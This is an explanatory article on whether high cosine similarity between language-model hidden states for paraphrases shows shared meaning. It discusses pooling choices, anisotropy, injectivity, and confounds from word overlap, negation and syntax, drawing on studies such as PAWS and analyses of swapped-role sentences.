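# Cosine Similarity of Hidden States Across Paraphrases as Evidence of Shared Meaning in Language Models

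## What the test measures and what it is meant to show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To study how a model represents meaning, researchers often take a paraphrase pair (two sentences with the same meaning but different wording), run each sentence through the model, and measure how closely the resulting vectors point in the same direction. If the directions are nearly the same, researchers commonly conclude that the model represents the two sentences as having the same meaning. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the vectors are and what else could make their directions similar.

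### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the decoder-only Transformer, the design behind GPT-style models. Such a model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes two updates for every token. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including the current one, and the second from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds both to the vector that came in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

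h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A sentence has many hidden states, one for each token at each layer. A seven-token sentence in a 32-layer model has 224 of them, and in a large model each has thousands of coordinates. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token's hidden states are the same whatever follows it, and only the last token's states can reflect the whole sentence.

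### One pair through the test

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied how models encode grammar and meaning in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, using ChatGPT's paraphrases of roughly 2,000 English sentences. One of their pairs is "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". These sentences share three of their ten distinct words ("must", "the" and "rules"), and the first is active while the second is passive.

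The model processes each sentence separately. If every word is one token, any given layer holds six hidden states for the first sentence and seven for the second. Six vectors do not line up with seven, so the researcher reduces each set to one vector, a step known as pooling. Averaging the hidden states is one way to do it; keeping only the last is another. That leaves two vectors of equal size, u and v, and the usual way to compare them is cosine similarity:

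cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Cosine does not depend on length, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of 1 even though the second is ten times as long. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) treats every choice of measure as a hypothesis about which features of the geometry carry meaning, and for cosine the hypothesis is that only direction does.

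The test needs cosines from many pairs to give a result. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) ran it at scale, comparing English prompts with their translations into Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, which are paraphrases in another language. They averaged each prompt's hidden states over all tokens, took the cosine for each pair, and averaged the cosines over pairs at each layer. These averages rose sharply in the early layers, held steady through the middle and declined towards the end.

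### From close vectors to the same meaning

Tamo and colleagues interpret the plateau as a shared space of meaning, and claim more generally that cosine similarity on averaged hidden states "robustly captures global, sequence-level semantic alignment". By this reasoning, the model represents the two sentences about the rules as meaning the same thing because their vectors are close.

Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, disputes the inference from a high cosine to shared meaning. The inference assumes that a sentence's meaning is a property of its own vector, so that comparing two vectors can show whether the meanings match. Deng holds that sameness of meaning is a relation that a model computes only when both sentences are in the same input. In a test where paraphrases and non-paraphrases shared equally many words, the cosine between separately processed sentences did little better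 than chance at distinguishing the paraphrases. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses a deliberately hard set of sentences, but the weakness it exposes in the inference is general. A high cosine for the rules pair might come from the three shared words, the common topic, or a component that all of the model's vectors share. Even if meaning does bring the vectors together, the model's later computation might not depend on that closeness.

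The test builds on two earlier lines of work. The first is sentence embeddings, vectors that developers train so that similar sentences lie close together and search engines can match queries to documents. Developers scored these systems on benchmarks of semantic textual similarity, which contain sentence pairs that people have rated for how alike they are. Deng points out that a system can do well on these benchmarks while barely distinguishing a paraphrase from a reshuffling of the same words. The second is representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008. Researchers can't match a brain recording to a model coordinate by coordinate, so they tabulate how similar every pair of stimuli is within each system and then compare the tables. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applies this idea to language models. For 5,000 nouns and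 eight models, it compares similarities between hidden states with similarities in how the models answer word-association tasks.

### Stable across paraphrases, different across meanings

The property that the test looks for is invariance, and a usable definition needs two conditions. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, give one. Let Φ(x) be the pooled vector for input x at some layer, let x₁ and x₂ be paraphrases, and let x₃ have a different meaning. Then invariance requires

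Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂) and Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃).

Acevedo and colleagues add the second condition to exclude what they call trivial collapse. Suppose a model assigned the same nonzero vector to every input. The two sentences about the rules would have cosine 1, a perfect score for stability. "We must carefully observe the rules" would also have cosine 1 with "We can barely see the stars", which they list as a sentence with the same grammatical template and an unrelated meaning. The model would satisfy the first condition even though its vectors carried no information about the input.

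*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, averaging hidden states over all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. A single token near the start of the input had such large values that it determined the direction of every average. A test on synonyms alone would have seemed to show perfect invariance. Less extreme versions of this problem are common because the hidden states of many models point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

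The opposite failure is also easy to construct. A function that assigns each distinct string its own random vector separates strings with different meanings, but it separates paraphrases just as widely, so it satisfies the second condition and fails the first.

Neither ≈ nor ≉ has a set threshold, so the test compares cosines between different kinds of pairs. A cosine of 0.95 for a paraphrase pair would be impressive if unrelated pairs (sentences drawn at random, with neither topic nor meaning in common) averaged 0.2, but uninformative if they also averaged 0.95. Unrelated pairs are an easy comparison, though, because their sentences differ in nearly everything. A contrast pair, whose sentences have nearly the same wording but different meanings, is a harder one. "The rules must be followed with care" and "The rules must be broken with care" share six of their seven words, while the first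 shares only three with its paraphrase, "We must carefully observe the rules". If a model's vectors mainly track wording, the contrast pair will have a higher cosine than the paraphrase pair.

### Why exact equality is not the question

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) proves that, under stated conditions, distinct inputs almost surely produce distinct hidden states. (A function is injective if no two inputs share an output.) This almost entirely rules out a simpler test, in which a model treats two sentences as equivalent if it gives them the same vector.

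The result applies to decoder-only Transformers with at least one attention head per layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length. The model's components must be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes each of them around every point. The smooth activation functions in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families meet this condition. The starting parameters must come from a random distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, with probability one over the random start, any two different inputs have different hidden states at the last token of the final layer.

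In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two inputs and treat the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. That function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, just as a curve in the plane has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting at which the two states differ. Parameters drawn at random from a distribution with a density therefore have probability zero of making the states equal. They then show that gradient steps cannot map a region of positive volume onto a set without volume, so the result still holds after training. There are only finitely many pairs of inputs up to the maximum length, so the parameter settings at which at least one pair's states coincide also form a set without volume.

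Real models depart from these conditions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that computers store parameters and hidden states at finite precision. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) adds that gradient clipping and low-precision training, both common, fall outside the proof that training preserves injectivity. Much of the evidence for actual models therefore comes from direct searches for identical states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 text samples, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer of any model they tested. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, while the threshold for counting two states as identical was 0.000001. Storing the parameters at 4 bits each produced no identical states either. After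 rounding the hidden states themselves to 4 bits, von Strauss did find a small number of identical states, but none at 8 bits or at full precision.

The two sentences about the rules will thus get different vectors in any ordinary model, however well it captures their shared meaning. Later layers still preserve the full wording, alongside whatever invariance to paraphrase the model has. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovered the exact text of all 100 prompts they tried, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of all tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

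The injectivity theorem sets no minimum distance between two states, so paraphrases can still lie much closer together than sentences with different meanings. It also does not guarantee a cosine below 1, since two distinct vectors can point in the same direction. Invariance is a matter of degree and depends on the measure. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* (2026) starts from this theorem and examines how distances between inputs change from layer to layer. Straight-line distance grew with depth for meaningful text, unrelated text and random tokens, mainly because the vectors grew longer. Centred cosine, which subtracts the average vector of a reference set before taking the cosine, revealed differences in meaning and topic.

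### The case for a test without training

The main alternative is a trained probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's hidden states. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the standard method, using grammatical categories as an example. Researchers collect sentences in which each word is labeled, for instance as a noun or verb, and record the model's hidden states. They then train the classifier to predict the labels from those states and check its accuracy on examples not used in training. A probe for paraphrase would take the vectors of two sentences and predict whether the sentences mean the same thing.

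When a probe succeeds, it is unclear how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the classifier, which may have memorised its examples or found a regularity in the labels unrelated to meaning. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this problem and distinguishes a group of methods that learn no new parameters, including representational similarity analysis. These methods avoid some of the problem. Cosine similarity also has no weights to adjust, so it cannot learn quirks of the labels. It takes little compute, with one pass through the model per sentence and one short calculation per pair, and does not need the thousands of labelled examples that fitting a classifier can take.

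The test still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide which sentences count as paraphrases. If the chosen paraphrases share more words than the chosen non-paraphrases, cosine similarity can reflect that difference in wording, even with no training. The researcher also chooses a layer, a pooling method and a measure. Dasgupta and colleagues mainly use the last token's hidden state, Acevedo and colleagues average or concatenate those of the last three tokens, and Tamo and colleagues average over all of them. These choices affect the results. In *From Associations to Activations*, hidden states best matched the models' word associations in the early and middle layers when they came from prompts about a word's meaning, but in later layers when they were averaged over many natural contexts. With 32 layers, two pooling methods and two measures, there are 128 versions of the test,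 and a researcher who runs them all and reports the best is doing some fitting by hand.

The test also requires access to the model's hidden states, which a commercial service that returns only text does not expose. Outside researchers therefore work with models whose developers have released the parameters. These models can be large. Acevedo and colleagues ran their main experiments on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

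## Choosing the sentences to compare

Suppose a researcher finds an average cosine of 0.9 for 500 paraphrase pairs and 0.4 for 500 unrelated pairs. Paraphrases are usually closer than unrelated sentences in wording and topic, and often in grammar, as well as in meaning. Any of these similarities could produce the gap, and the comparison cannot show which ones do.

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) illustrates the problem with three phrases: "Flights from New York to Florida", "Flights to Florida from NYC" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The first two mean the same thing, while the third uses exactly the words of the first to describe the opposite journey. If each phrase were represented by its word counts, the first and third would have a cosine similarity of 1, and the first and second only 0.73.

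Pairs like the opposite journeys are rare in ordinary collections of paraphrases. The Quora Question Pairs corpus has about 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 of them contain identical words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A system can therefore do well on the corpus by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early Transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, to recognise paraphrases in this corpus. It reached over 90% accuracy on Quora's own pairs but 33% on reordered pairs built from the same questions. Adding about 12,000 reordered pairs to the training data raised its accuracy on reordered pairs to 85%. This experiment used a trained classifier rather than cosine similarity, but the shortage of reordered pairs would affect an untrained comparison in the same way.

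### Varying meaning and wording separately

The remedy is to choose sentences so that meaning and wording vary independently. This requires a measure of lexical overlap. A common one is the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words that two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The table below pairs "The rules must be followed with care" with six other sentences.

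| Kind of pair | Second sentence | Overlap | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, high overlap | The rules must be obeyed with care | 0.75 | Yes |
| Contrast pair | The rules must be broken with care | 0.75 | No |
| Paraphrase, low overlap | We must carefully observe the rules | 0.30 | Yes |
| Reworded, meaning changed | We must carefully ignore the rules | 0.30 | No |
| Unrelated | Her train left before noon | 0 | No |
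| Translation | Die Regeln müssen sorgfältig befolgt werden | 0 | Yes |

The "obeyed" and "broken" sentences each replace one word of the original, so if the "obeyed" sentence has the higher cosine with the original, word overlap cannot be the reason. The "observe" and "ignore" sentences allow the same comparison at low overlap. The hardest comparison is still between the low-overlap paraphrase and the contrast pair, because the paraphrase is closer in meaning but the contrast pair is closer in wording.

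Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, used this arrangement to audit sentence-embedding models. Each of 20 base texts had four partners: two with high word overlap and two with low. In each pair, one partner agreed with the base text and the other reversed its meaning. Frias points out that adversarial sets such as PAWS lack texts that agree in meaning but share few words. Without them, an experiment can show that a model notices a reversal, but not that it recognises the same message in different words.

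Unrelated pairs are still useful as a baseline for the other cosines. Translated pairs share almost no words except names and numbers, although related languages have many similar-looking words. But translated pairs still share a topic, since the German sentence in the table is also about rules. To control for topic, a researcher would add a German sentence about breaking the rules and check that its cosine with the English original is lower than the translation's.

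The control for grammar is a pair of sentences that share only their structure. Acevedo and colleagues, for example, matched "We can barely see the stars" to "We must carefully observe the rules". If such pairs score well above unrelated pairs, some of the similarity between paraphrases could come from structure.

Low word overlap also does not rule out a word-by-word match, because a model may give synonyms similar vectors without combining them into a sentence meaning. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this with 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds. For example, an "eager beaver" is a hardworking person, but replacing each word with a synonym gives "impatient rodent", which has the wrong meaning. The researchers placed the original, a human-supplied paraphrase and the word-by-word version in the same sentence. They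 also added random replacements of similar frequency, because frequency can affect a word's vector. A model that captures the idiom should put "hardworking person" closer to the original than "impatient rodent" is. They tested models up to Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and concluded that none yet represented idiomatic meaning accurately, even though similarities were high throughout.

### The same two words in reverse

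*Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) showed early on how much a result can depend on word overlap. It tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa on two-word phrases from BiRD, a set of 3,345 pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, "average person" and "ordinary citizen" have a rating of 0.724, while "average person" and "country" have 0.255.

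For every layer of every model, Yu and Ettinger formed one vector per phrase, computed the cosine for each pair, and correlated the cosines with the human ratings. They formed the vectors in several ways, such as averaging the phrase's tokens or taking its last word. On the full set, the cosines matched human judgement well, and averaging gave the highest correlations. In four of the five models, the correlation for averaged vectors peaked at the first layer, before most of the model's computation. This is early evidence that the match depended more on the individual words than on how the model combined them.

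Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which the second phrase reverses the first. "Adult female" and "female adult" mean much the same and are rated 0.812, while "law school" and "school law" differ in meaning and are rated 0.382. Both phrases in each pair contain the same words, so word overlap is constant and cannot predict the ratings. The correlations dropped sharply in every model, often to about zero. They repeated the test with the phrases inside sentences from Wikipedia, since a bare two-word input is unusual for these models. The correlations on reversed pairs rose somewhat but all stayed below 0.3.

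Some of the fall may instead come from a narrower range of ratings, which shrinks correlations. Phrases made of the same two words are probably seldom rated as completely unrelated. Yu and Ettinger also put the second phrase into a sentence they had found for the first, and the result can read oddly.

Their second experiment replaced correlations with a classifier, a small neural network trained to tell paraphrases from non-paraphrases using the vectors of both phrases. They took the paraphrases from PPDB, a large paraphrase database, and made the non-paraphrases by pairing phrases at random. The network was highly accurate on 13,050 pairs with varying word overlap. They then repeated the experiment with 11,770 pairs in which exactly 50% of the words matched. For example, "communication infrastructure" appeared with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure"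 as a non-paraphrase. (PPDB has too few reversed pairs to train a classifier on.) Each phrase had as many paraphrases as non-paraphrases, so the network could not learn the answer from one phrase alone. Accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and adding sentence context raised the best result only to about 60%.

The network could combine coordinates in ways that cosine similarity cannot, so the limits of cosine similarity probably do not fully explain the weak result on reversed pairs. Either these vectors held little information about the meaning of the whole phrase, or they held it in a form that a network with one hidden layer could not extract.

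### Swapping who did what

Whole sentences allow a sharper contrast, because swapping two nouns can reverse who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) began with 94 active sentences in which either participant could plausibly have performed the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They wrote four variants of each, one for each combination of same or different meaning and same or different syntax. Two variants reuse the original nouns and verb, and the other two replace them with near-synonyms.

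They ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). Each sentence's vector was the hidden state at the final full stop or, for BERT, at a special opening token. Before computing cosines, they standardised every coordinate by subtracting its average over a large set of other sentences and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a few very large coordinates could not determine the result. They reported results for the last layer, but the main findings held across layers and when they averaged over all tokens.

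The table shows the results for the four variants of the example sentence. The overlap column gives each variant's Jaccard index with "The lawyer saved the author". The cosine ranks were the same in all four models.

| Variant | Meaning | Syntax | Overlap | Cosine rank | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Same | 1.00 | 1 | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Different | 0.67 | 2 | High |
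| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Same | 0.14 | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Different | 0.11 | 4 | Low |

Denning and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the four variants differed. The test ranks the variants within each of the 94 sets and checks whether the ranks agree across sets. The statistic would be 282 if every set had the same order. It was 223.0 for BERT, 243.2 for GPT-2, 119.7 for Llama 2 and 136.9 for Persimmon. All four values are far higher than expected by chance, though the order was less consistent in the two larger models.

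In the critical comparison, the swapped sentence, which has the opposite meaning, was closer to the original than the passive was in every model (z = 8.34, 8.23, 6.86 and 7.14, in the same order of models). This would happen in an estimated 95 to 100% of sentence sets for BERT and 77 to 91% for Llama 2.

People rated the same kinds of pairs in the opposite order. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate similarity from 1 to 100, and each person saw one pair of each kind among unrelated filler pairs. Participants rated the passive as much more similar to the original than the swapped sentence (z = 9.27). They did not reliably distinguish the passive from the near-synonym version, or the two variants with reversed roles from each other. Their ratings depended almost entirely on who did what to whom. These ratings covered only 24 of the sentence sets, but the models' scores were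 also significantly higher for the swapped sentence within those 24.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' vectors more than the roles of agent and patient do, but their design does not fully isolate syntax. The swapped sentence has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by" and so differs from the original in syntax, words and length. Word overlap alone would predict the whole order of the cosines, as the table shows. Syntax especially struggles to explain the result for "The attorney rescued the writer", which matches the original in meaning and structure but had a lower cosine with it than the passive did in all four models. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that shared nouns and verbs may account for this.

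A better-matched test would compare the original with two passives, "The author was saved by the lawyer" and "The lawyer was saved by the author". These have the same words, length and construction, but only the first describes the original event. They still differ in noun order, because only the second puts the lawyer first, as the original does. Adding another construction can offset this. "It was the lawyer who saved the author" keeps both the meaning and the noun order of the original, while "It was the author who saved the lawyer" changes both. Averaging the similarities over the two constructions would keep noun order from favouring either meaning. Denning and colleagues used twelve constructions in their second experiment, mainly to train classifiers.

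The four models date from 2018 to 2023, and none is large by current standards. The effect of shared words seems to persist in larger models, at least for single words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied nine models ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, the average cosine similarity between activations was higher for the same word used in two senses than for two synonyms.

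### Negation and antonyms

Negation makes the problem worse because writers usually reverse an instruction by inserting or changing one word, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In naturally written texts, Frias found that reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. If researchers collect opposites and paraphrases without controlling overlap, the opposites will therefore look more alike than the paraphrases do.

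*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a sentence-embedding model. The original sentence states that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96. Negating the sentence gave 0.98, even though only the negation changes the message.

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues ran a much larger test on five open language models released in 2023 and 2024, described in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025). They sampled 1,200 words from a dictionary database and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write pairs of sentences using those words, with several kinds of change between the sentences in a pair. They reported the average angle between the two sentences' vectors, where a smaller angle means a higher cosine. For comparison, they included SBERT and SimCSE, two smaller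 models trained specifically to produce sentence embeddings.

| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Active to passive | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.1° | 27.2° |
| Llama 2 | 12.9° | 16.8° | 22.8° | 27.9° | 26.4° |
| Mistral | 11.2° | 14.9° | 19.7° | 24.0° | 25.9° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 18.7° | 24.5° | 31.1° | 31.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 15.5° | 20.1° |
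| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 25.1° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 15.5° | 26.2° |

In all five language models, a sentence was closer to its negation, or to a version with one word replaced by its antonym, than to its paraphrases or passive forms. This agrees with Denning and colleagues' result from swapping nouns. For Llama 3, an angle of 17.0° corresponds to a cosine of 0.96 and 27.2° to 0.89. In SBERT and SimCSE, the passive was closer than the antonym version or the negation, which suggests that training on sentence similarity can partly overcome the effect.

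The synonym and antonym changes each replace a single word, but the antonym moved the vector further in every model, by 4.6° in Llama 3 and 1.3° in OpenELM. This suggests that the vectors do respond to the change in meaning, although rewording moves them more. Comparisons between columns are approximate because Claude wrote different material for each kind of change, and the sentences may differ in length or topic.

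Frias tested the same idea on nine configurations of embedding models, controlling word overlap. When a reversal of meaning kept most of the original sentence's words and a restatement kept few, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When overlap was equal, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The size of this change is clearest in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that the opposite-meaning pair always has the higher cosine. With close opposites and distant agreements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of model configuration and task. With balanced sentences, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815. When only reversals and paraphrases that kept about 72% overlap were compared,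 the two strongest configurations scored between 0.79 and 0.90. The same models could therefore appear either incapable of recognising a reversal or fairly good at it, depending on the sentences.

The study is small, with ten base texts per task, one annotator and one author. It tested embedding models, so the exact scores may not carry over to the hidden states of a text-generating model. The mechanism should still apply, because it is a property of the sentences.

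Contrast pairs should also include changes other than negation. Frias audited a deployed system that uses cosine to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. On two sets of texts, the system detected negation at close to chance. It did worse when "must" was weakened to "should", with an AUROC of 0 on one set and 0.125 on the other, and nearly as badly on changes of quantity or unit.

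Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" can get similar vectors because they occur in the same contexts, and models learn from contexts (Diera and Scherp, 2026, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*). Replacing a word with its antonym is therefore a severe test, but a high cosine does not mean that the model cannot distinguish the two words. When Diera and Scherp trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, antonym pairs were the easiest relation to identify, with up to 98% accuracy.

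*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports a similar result for negation in the same model. Even in the early layers, a single direction approximately separated the hidden states of phrases from those of the same phrases preceded by "not". Such a difference can be consistent and still barely affect the cosine. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 are only 0.2 apart, but if that gap always lies in the same direction, a later layer could read it reliably. A high cosine between contrasting sentences is therefore evidence that meaning accounts for a small part of the overall geometry, but it doesn't show that the model ignores meaning.

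### Matching overlap or adjusting for it

Matching sentences by hand is laborious and can fail without the author noticing. Frias first tried to write balanced texts directly, but within groups meant to have the same overlap, the average overlap was 0.721 for one class and 0.520 for the other, which was enough to bias the result. Frias then generated texts to match a target overlap for each base text, without running any embedding model on them. Researchers should therefore report the measured overlap for each kind of pair.

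The alternative is to leave the sentences as they are and adjust the similarities afterwards. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) does this for the wording of questionnaire items. It predicts each pair's similarity from surface features, including length and shared words, letter sequences and word beginnings, and keeps the part that these features do not explain. Word beginnings and letter sequences catch matches that the Jaccard index misses, such as "care" and "carefully". The paper's second approach is to average the vectors of 30 rewrites of each item, so that no single phrasing determines the item's position.

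Adjustment relies on a stable relationship between wording and similarity, and Frias found a case where this did not hold. Frias fitted a model that combined cosine with word overlap on the balanced texts, then used it to detect changed instructions in two other sets of texts, written separately. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on changed and unchanged instructions) was 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, where guessing would score 0.5. Overlaps for the faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. Adjustment also cannot help if every paraphrase has low overlap and every contrast pair has high overlap, because the data then provide no basis for estimating how either would score at the other level.

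### Checking that paraphrases keep their meaning

All of these comparisons assume that the paired sentences mean the same thing. Researchers increasingly use language models to write the paraphrases, and a convenient way to check them is to discard pairs whose cosine similarity in an embedding model falls below a cutoff. This is circular, because the pairs are then selected for high cosine similarity, which is also the result being tested for.

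The filter also selects for the wrong property. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, studied automatic scores that compare sentences through the vectors of BERT and related models. They modelled each score as a weighted sum:

score = α · meaning + β · syntax + γ · overlap + δ · word form + error

Meaning is measured by a human rating, syntax by the similarity of the two sentences' grammatical trees, overlap by the share of words they have in common, and word form by grammatical features such as tense. All variables are standardised, so their weights can be compared. On machine translations paired with human reference translations, the weight on meaning ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 across scores, and the weight on overlap from 0.24 to 0.64. A cutoff on such a score tends to discard the low-overlap paraphrases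 that the test needs most and to keep high-overlap sentences whose meaning has changed.

Frias audited a deployed filter of this kind, which accepted any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of these, with a cosine of 0.9608, turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug. The altered rewrites had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997 and the 15 faithful ones from 0.869 to 0.993, so no cutoff would have separated them. A better embedding model did not help on new texts. Neither did a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, whose AUROC fell from 0.831 on the first set of texts to 0.533 on the second.

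Human judgement avoids the circularity, and Zhang and colleagues' procedure for PAWS is a useful model. They generated candidate pairs with two programs. One swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and kept results that a language model scored as natural. The other translated sentences into German and back, which tends to preserve meaning while changing word order. Annotators first corrected or rejected ungrammatical swapped sentences without seeing the originals. Five people then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

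Their counts also show that neither method of generating pairs guarantees the correct label. Raters judged that 5% of the back-translated pairs were not paraphrases, while 12% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia and 33% of those from Quora were. "Adult female" and "female adult", for example, don't work as a contrast pair because swapping the words leaves the meaning unchanged. If a researcher labelled every swap as a change of meaning, up to a third of the contrast pairs could be paraphrases, and their high cosines would wrongly be treated as evidence against the model.

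Raters also disagree about some pairs. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether "why is 20th-century music so different from 21st-century music" means the same as the question with the centuries reversed, three of five raters answered no. Both questions concern the same difference, but they differ in which century's music needs explaining. Neither label is reliable for such a pair, so Zhang and colleagues excluded it from their experiments.

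## Turning a sentence into one vector

Pooling reduces a sentence's hidden states to one vector, and researchers usually do it in one of four ways. The first three are to keep the last token's hidden state, average the hidden states of all tokens, or concatenate the last few tokens' hidden states into one longer vector. The fourth is to prompt the model to sum up the sentence and keep the hidden state where the answer would begin.

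### Early tokens and later words

Because no token can attend to later ones, the hidden state of "lawyer" in "The lawyer saved the author" cannot reflect that the lawyer saves anyone. The state of "saved" can reflect who did the saving but not who was saved. In the passive, "The author was saved by the lawyer", "author" comes before "saved" and "lawyer" comes after it. The average hidden states of the two sentences can therefore differ even if the model represents the same event by the end of both.

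Early tokens can also make sentences with opposite meanings look alike. "The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" describe opposite events, but they start with the same two words, so the hidden states of "The" and "author" are identical in both at every layer. If every word is one token, these states make up two of the five vectors averaged for the first sentence and two of the seven for the second. "The lawyer was saved by the author" means the same as the first sentence but shares only the state of the initial "The" with it.

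Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested for this problem in Mistral-7B with sets of three sentences written by GPT-4. For example, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" should be closer to "Summer is her favorite but not the temp." than to "She loves summer for the warm evenings", which starts with the same three words. Averaging did well at identifying the better match when the wrong candidate differed from the right one in the first half, but poorly when they differed only in the second half.

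### Why averaging loses word order

Take the last N hidden states of two sentences, u₁ to u_N and v₁ to v_N. The dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine, depends on how the researcher combines them:

concatenation: u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + … + u_N·v_N

average: (1/N²) × the sum of uᵢ·vⱼ over every i and every j

Concatenating the hidden states means that cosine similarity compares only tokens in the same position. If they are averaged instead, it compares every token of one sentence with every token of the other, so shuffling the hidden states within a sentence would not change the result.

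Acevedo and colleagues compared the two methods in DeepSeek-V3. Concatenation needs the same number of tokens from every sentence, so they used the last six tokens for sentences with matching grammar and the last three for paraphrases, which were the lengths of the shortest sentences in each set. They measured neighbour-rank similarity, which is higher when a sentence's nearest neighbours in one set of vectors are also near its counterpart in another. It is about 0 for unrelated sets and 1 when the nearest neighbours coincide.

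For sentences with matching grammar, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars", concatenation gave scores above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging lowered them throughout, though they stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases the effect was the opposite, and averaging raised the scores. Acevedo and colleagues attribute both results to the loss of information about position, and the formulas above support them. Sentences with the same grammar have a pronoun opposite a pronoun and a verb opposite a verb, so comparing position by position suits them. Paraphrases often express the same idea at different positions, and averaging can still match those words up. (The score ranks neighbours by distance rather than cosine, but after scaling every vector to length 1, as they did, the two give the same ranking.)

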